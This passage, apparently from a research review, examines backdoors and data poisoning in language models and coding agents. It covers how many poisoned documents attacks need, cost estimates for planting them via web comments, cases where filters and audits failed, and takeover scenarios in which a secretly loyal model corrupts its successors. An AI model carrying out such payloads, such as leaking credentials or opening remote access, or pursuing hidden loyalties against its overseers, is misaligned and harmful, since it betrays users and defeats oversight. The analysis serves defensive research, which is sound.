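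Triggered behaviour is much easier to remove when the training data includes the trigger. A small replication on a personal website, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, taught the models to produce the hostile phrase with a success rate above 95 per cent. One pass through another 1,000 examples removed the behaviour almost completely. *Sleeper Agents* (2026) concludes that small models can't resist removal. But the second dataset appears to have paired the trigger with good answers, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

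### Suppressed backdoors

A success rate of zero doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. When the Llama researchers trained their pirate models to speak normally again, the hostile phrase returned. The pirate voice had probably spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the phrase without erasing its link to the trigger. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and came back as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A developer who stopped at the low point would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

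Agents can also keep recognising a trigger after they stop acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that caused harmful actions such as transferring money. Then, acting as a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they planted a second backdoor with their own trigger to try to overwrite the first. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training the model to behave normally on the second trigger removed nearly all the remaining backdoors.

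Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one treated model, although it now completed the user's task. Planting two to four backdoors together made them harder to overwrite, and the defender's backdoor erased only about 36 per cent of them.

### Strength that the success rate misses

Two backdoors can have nearly the same success rate in tests and still differ in strength. If one model gives the payload a probability of 99 per cent and another gives it 99.999 per cent, a test with 100 prompts will barely distinguish them. But the second model's loss on the payload is about a thousand times lower, and its backdoor may take far more clean training to remove.

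Zhan and colleagues tested this with the coding agents that leaked credentials. They made variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in this loss, then gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, the weakest variants leaked credentials on 23 per cent of triggered tests, and the strongest on up to 95 per cent.

The direction of the clean updates matters too. For one small update,

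backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η (g_b · g_c)

where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor by accident. If they point in opposing directions, clean training wears it away. The product was negative in all three original agents, which fits the steep fall in their success rates during fine-tuning. The formula holds only for a single step, so it can't predict the result of thousands.

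Reinforcement learning afterwards had little effect on the backdoors that remained. In one test of the 30-billion-parameter agent, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent, though with 100 prompts that could be chance.

### Simple and complex behaviours under the same clean training

The Llama researchers then compared how well 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-weight model survived the same clean training. Some had a fixed payload, such as one refusal sentence, and others had a more open one, such as working insults into a real answer or explaining a refusal at length. Durability varied widely between backdoors, but the researchers found no significant difference between fixed and open payloads. None of these payloads depended on an intermediate result, so the comparison covers only one kind of complexity.

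Across all the experiments, both easily learned and harder-to-learn behaviours sometimes persisted and sometimes did not. The table sorts behaviours by how much data the experimenters used and how much of the behaviour remained after clean training.

| Data used to plant it | Mostly kept | Mostly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively little | Recommending an invented textbook (10 altered examples); gibberish (about a million tokens) | German switch in Pythia (a few thousand texts); leaking credentials (2,345 pairs of examples) |
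| A lot | Shell command triggered by a file path (about 500,000 documents); hostile phrase in the normal 8-billion-weight Llama (100,000 examples) | Hostile phrase in the distilled 70-billion-weight Llama with Adam (470,000 examples); overwriting tests, learned from documents (150 million tokens) |

Researchers chose these amounts, and most never looked for the minimum. The hostile phrase is a very simple payload that a model could probably learn from far fewer than 100,000 examples. The clean training also differed between experiments. The table therefore can't show whether behaviours that are hard to learn tend to last longer, only that the number of examples used to train a backdoor doesn't predict how long it lasts.

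Nobody seems to have measured both quantities for a simple and a multi-step behaviour in the same model. The experiment with invented people and towns could measure both if the researchers gave all the poisoned models the same clean training at the end. They would first have to train the "repeat", "town" and "person" backdoors to the same loss. If they matched only the success rates, a backdoor might last longer just because the model had learned it more thoroughly.

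## What the differences mean for attackers and defenders

Teaching a behaviour that takes 500,000 poisoned documents may be impractical for someone posting on other people's websites, but not for someone who publishes a finished model. How much protection this difficulty gives therefore depends on how the attacker gets examples into the training data.

### Placing documents in web text

Graf and colleagues multiplied three figures to get their estimate that an attempt to comment on a given page has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in training data. They checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones. The software that extracts the main text kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages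 that still contained one passed the filters used for Olmo 3's training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Dividing a poison count by this figure gives the number of pages an attacker would have to try. Most attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments, so the last column of the table counts only the comments the attacker manages to post. The poison counts come from the sections on gibberish and the shell command.

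| Poisoned documents needed | Behaviour | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish | about 190,000 | about 6,300 |
| 2,500 | A trace of the shell command | about 1.9 million | about 63,000 |
| 500,000 | The shell command in the main runs | about 370 million | about 13 million |

Graf and colleagues consider the first of these budgets feasible with automated commenting. The last would require a huge campaign, which website owners would have many chances to notice.

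These figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, whereas the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and AI companies may collect and filter pages differently. The researchers also posted nothing on real websites, some of which may block automated comments in ways that a stored copy doesn't show. They found that text in automated advertisements almost never reaches the training data, because it is missing from the text that crawlers extract.

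Graf and colleagues tested whether comments could affect a model by training models with up to 1.3 billion weights on comments that promoted one company over a rival. At the lowest poison rate, the largest model's training data contained about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. That model preferred the promoted company in 63.7 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 53.6 and 51.3 per cent, so little of this untriggered preference remained.

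Some datasets are much cheaper to poison. *LAION-400M*, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of links. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains that such a list still pointed to and change what people downloaded from them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of this dataset, or 40,000 items, at about $60. The gibberish backdoor needed far fewer items. But the method works only when developers download the content themselves from old links. Carlini and colleagues also studied poisoning through edits to Wikipedia, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Olmo 3's data.

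An outsider could therefore realistically plant hundreds of poisoned documents, and perhaps thousands. Planting hundreds of thousands would usually take a large organisation or an unusually exposed dataset. A behaviour that needs a thousand times as many poisoned documents is thus much less of a threat from an outsider.

### Fine-tuning data and shared weights

A contractor who writes part of a fine-tuning dataset might contribute a few hundred examples as part of their normal work, which is more than most of the simple backdoors in this kind of experiment needed. The hidden agent action in *SilentCall* needed at least 750, and a single contributor might struggle to supply that many without anyone reading them.

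The limit barely applies to customers of fine-tuning services and publishers of modified models, because they can have a language model generate thousands of examples. A fine-tuning service can inspect what the customer uploads, but testing a dataset on its own can miss a backdoor that appears only after the dataset is mixed with clean data (see the section on how models learn which cue is the trigger). People who download a finished model usually can't see its training data at all.

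In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make coding agents run malicious code. Three of them also worked on the *Kerkoporta* experiments, in which Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights. The researchers started with about 2,400 clean records of an agent completing programming tasks, then added poisoned records in which the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working. Each poisoned record was paired with a clean copy that lacked the trigger. The payload was one of three fixed actions: deleting the user's files, leaking the user's commands or opening the machine to remote access.

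| Poisoned records | Success on new tasks from the training collection | Success in unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 240 (one payload tested) | Some, depending on the model | 0% |
| About 600 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| About 1,200 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

Six hundred records were plenty for the backdoor to work on tasks similar to those in training, which is the usual test. Making it work in unfamiliar projects took about twice as many, although the trigger and payload were the same. An attacker who plants records on the open web might struggle to add the extra 600, but one who generates the whole dataset could add them easily. Syros and colleagues trained each backdoor on a single graphics processor.

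The same control made a more selective trigger possible. In another experiment, the models were supposed to act only if the trigger appeared and the software around the agent also offered a particular tool. The researchers included examples in which only one condition held. The backdoor then worked 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 95 per cent in the larger, and it never activated when the tool was missing. The models still only had to detect two visible features, with no chain of inference, but such a trigger lets an attacker target the users of one product.

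The backdoors also worked in software that the researchers had not used in training, but less reliably. In the program whose command format differed most from the training software, success fell from 97 to 37 per cent for the smaller model and from 91 to 63 per cent for the larger. An attacker who publishes a model can't choose where people will run it, so making a backdoor work in unfamiliar software may be a bigger obstacle than the number of poisoned examples needed.

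A publisher may not need training data to plant a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that changes a model's weights directly, without retraining, and so uses no poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's processing units, was enough to add a short payload. Direct editing seems best suited to short, fixed payloads, since someone who edits weights by hand has to know which change produces the behaviour.

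### Simple payloads that do serious harm

All three payloads of Syros and colleagues were fixed actions, as was the download command of Hu and colleagues, which fetches a script that the attacker can rewrite at any time. Once an agent has opened a machine to the attacker, a person or another program can explore it, choose what to steal and change tactics if something fails. The model doesn't have to carry out the hard part of the attack, so the difficulty of teaching it multi-step behaviour no longer protects anyone.

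An agent can hand control to an attacker only if it can run the required action and reach the attacker. A model that writes summaries on an isolated computer can't do this, so it would have to select which facts to leave out without the attacker's help. Complex behaviour matters most in cases like this, where the attacker can't send further instructions.

Low complexity can also matter in the most extreme scenarios. In the research note from Forethought, published in January 2026, Tom Davidson describes three poisoning attacks that could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research:

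- The model pursues a hidden goal at all times, such as advancing one person's interests.
- The model pursues a hidden goal only after it sees a password.
- A password removes the model's safeguards, so that it obeys whatever instructions follow.

A model that has a hidden goal and does most of a company's AI research could tamper with its successors so that they share the goal, and those systems could eventually seize power for the attacker. An insider could spread the password from one copy of the model to the next by putting it in shared code or standing instructions.

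The password that only removes safeguards requires the model to learn much less, because the insider supplies the goal. The insider could then use the obedient model to plant a loyalty in later models or to take over the models that monitor for misuse. Davidson finds this attack much less worrying than the others but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. It is also the closest of the three to existing experiments, since Souly and colleagues used 100 examples to teach a chat model to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present. Evidence that full loyalty is hard to learn would therefore do little to rule out this simpler route to it.

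### Would complex behaviours be easier to filter out?

If complex behaviours need more poisoned examples, defenders should have more chances to find them. Suppose that each poisoned document has a one-in-1,000 chance of attracting attention. The chance that someone notices at least one of n documents is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 22 per cent for 250 documents, 92 per cent for 2,500 and practically 100 per cent for 500,000.

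Filtering is also easier when the attacker needs many documents to get through. If a behaviour needs 250 documents and the attacker has placed 2,500, the filter has to remove more than 90 per cent of them. If the attacker has placed 25,000, it has to remove more than 99 per cent, which is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall. But if a behaviour needs 500,000 documents and the attacker has placed 600,000, removing 17 per cent is enough.

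Complex behaviours may also need more explicit examples. Lamerton and Roger's training data contained roughly 39,000 conversations in which a model encouraged extreme acts on behalf of the same politician. Anyone who searched the data for the politician's name would have found a clear pattern.

Both parts of this argument assume that a poisoned example is recognisable. If a filter can't recognise any of them, it will miss them all, whether there are 250 or 500,000. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested an attack of this kind in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026). They instructed a language model to be fond of a target, such as Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary requests. They then removed the answers that mentioned the target. Models from several families, including GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, still picked up the fondness after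 fine-tuning on the remaining answers.

Two much stronger defences also failed. In one, GPT-5 mini was given the target and an exact description of the attack, checked every example three times and removed any that it flagged even once. In the other, it paraphrased every answer, which should have destroyed any signal in the choice of words. Draganov and colleagues say they don't know what the poison consists of, since it is neither in the examples related to the target nor entirely in the wording of the answers.

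They also used this method to plant a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The same defences had little effect. They failed to teach the model the reverse, which was to favour Reagan in prompts about Catholicism.

The Phantom Transfer results are strong evidence against relying on a filter that only looks for suspicious examples, but weak evidence about complex behaviour. A model with a general fondness for something doesn't have to recognise an opportunity, plan several steps or hide what it is doing. Banerjee, a writer on AI policy, distinguishes ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties as three types of attack on a model, and most of the Phantom Transfer results fall under ideological bias.

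The attack also used a lot of poison relative to the clean data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, and Draganov and colleagues infer that the share of poison matters more than the count. The comparison isn't conclusive, because both datasets may have contained more than enough poison. A commenter on their post plausibly suggested that the result differs from that of Souly and colleagues because this attack has no trigger, so clean examples work against a fondness that affects every answer. If that is right, an outsider would find it very hard to use this method on pretraining data, where even a large campaign would supply only a tiny share.

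Draganov and colleagues say it is an open question whether more sophisticated aims need a greater "mass" of poison, and that nobody has a good way to measure sophistication or mass. Another commenter objected that sophistication also depends on the model, because no amount of poison can make a model scheme if it lacks the ability. For now, the filtering argument is reasonable for behaviours that only explicit examples can teach, but nobody has shown which behaviours those are. One model inferred a historical persona from 90 harmless facts (see the section on indirect examples), which suggests that models can sometimes learn even an elaborate behaviour without explicit examples.

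### Filters and records of where data came from

Developers increasingly have language models rewrite web pages before training on them, and this works better against some kinds of poison than others. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison and from poison that taught a model to repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims used as poison survived. Hu and colleagues' declarations state a rule in ordinary technical prose, so they look more like those claims than like gibberish, and rewriting might leave many of them intact. Gibberish is easy to teach with 250 documents, but it also seems to be one of the easiest kinds of poison to remove.

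Defenders can use provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from, without having to recognise bad content. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could treat comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Measures like these would make attacks through comments harder, whatever behaviour the attacker wanted to teach. They would be less effective against a poisoned article on the attacker's own website or poisoned data from a trusted contributor.

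Davidson sorts defences into three plans. In Plan A, a company keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data, audits its finished models and prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another. Plan B is the same without the records, which Davidson considers essential against catastrophic attacks, so Davidson expects that it won't be enough in the end. In Plan C, the company only audits its models, and Davidson suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies worked this way. Under Plan C, an insider could replace the audited model with a disloyal one without poisoning any data.

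If someone discovers a backdoor, the developer can also use records to trace the examples behind it and look for others from the same source. But a record doesn't guarantee that the source is honest, and data like Phantom Transfer's would still look harmless to anyone who checked it.

### Are experimental backdoors realistic?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and argue that many backdoors in research would never reach users, because the usual method, a cheap round of fine-tuning, visibly damages the model. Their models became much easier to trick into answering harmful requests, even without the trigger. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, accuracy on a truthfulness test changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points, and the changes on three other standard tests were mostly close to zero. The researchers add that attackers probably wouldn't limit themselves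 to one phrase that produces one behaviour, now that models are much better at recognising their own situation.

If they are right, the low poison counts in fine-tuning experiments understate how much work a usable attack takes. Syros and colleagues ran into the same problem and partly solved it by giving each model a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks after planting the backdoor.

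| Measure | Original model | After planting the backdoor | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights: terminal tasks | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion weights: software repairs | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 4 billion weights: attack success | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights: terminal tasks | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights: software repairs | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
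| 9 billion weights: attack success | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

The smaller model regained most of its ability and did better than the original on terminal tasks. That comparison slightly favours the attacker, since the original model had no extra reinforcement learning. The larger model's scores barely recovered, mainly because it often ran out of time. With timed-out runs excluded, it did better than the original on terminal tasks and nearly as well on repairs. The backdoor stayed about equally strong throughout.

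The criticism applies much less to poisoned pretraining data, because Hu and colleagues' models learned the backdoor along with everything else and performed about as well as clean models.

Whether anyone notices the damage also depends on who checks the model. Hughes and colleagues could see it because they had clean versions of the same models to compare. Someone who downloads a model advertised as good at programming expects it to differ from the original, and may have nothing else to compare it with. The criticism is strongest for models from large companies, which test each new version closely, and weakest for the many modified models that people share online.

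### Audits of the finished model

Finding a model's trigger is much harder than noticing that the model is odd. Hughes and colleagues gave the auditor the weights and a description of what the backdoor was meant to do, which they consider necessary because every model responds to countless harmless cues. They then tested a dictionary of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on models trained to drop their refusals. The real trigger usually scored high, but so did many other tokens, and in one model it ranked near the middle. A standard method that searches for effective prompts never recovered it. A more elaborate method, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered it 42 per cent of the time.

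Such searches quickly become impractical as triggers get more complex. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 one-token triggers and 10 billion two-token triggers. If the trigger is a condition, such as the message being about someone whose spouse comes from Turku, it can't be listed as a sequence of tokens at all. Multi-step triggers would therefore be very hard to find, though they may also be hard to teach to a model.

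Auditors can look for traces of the poisoning instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports three signs found by Microsoft's researchers. The trigger produces an unusual pattern of attention and makes the output much less random, the model tends to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data, and approximate versions of the trigger also work. These signs best fit a model trained to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. A model that composes a different answer each time would probably show a smaller drop in randomness, and one that inferred its trigger from indirect examples would have no trigger text to reproduce.

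Direct edits to weights leave a different kind of trace, and Microsoft reports that leading AI agents can spot the anomalous changes that Lazarus makes. Auditing a model through conversation alone is harder. Davidson thought that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of early 2026, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors found almost nothing unless they knew the politician's name. The loyalty they were looking for was narrow, and a loyalty that affected every conversation might be easier to notice.

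### Limits on what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues regard control over an agent's actions as the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean data and a harmful agent eventually has to take a harmful action, whatever its trigger. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions its task requires, allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have another program check each action first. None of these measures requires knowing the trigger, which helps most when the trigger is something as ordinary as a file path.

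Restrictions on an agent's actions work best against the simple payloads that are easiest to teach. An agent that can't contact unknown servers can't download the attacker's script, and one that can write only to a temporary copy of a project can't destroy the original. However, the restrictions have to cover every serious action, and users often want agents because they can work without asking for permission.

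A harmful action that looks like the agent's normal work can pass all these checks. A coding agent must be allowed to write code, so limiting its permissions won't stop it from adding a subtle security flaw, and the person who approves the change may miss it. A biased policy analysis or a summary that leaves out a damaging fact can pass in the same way.
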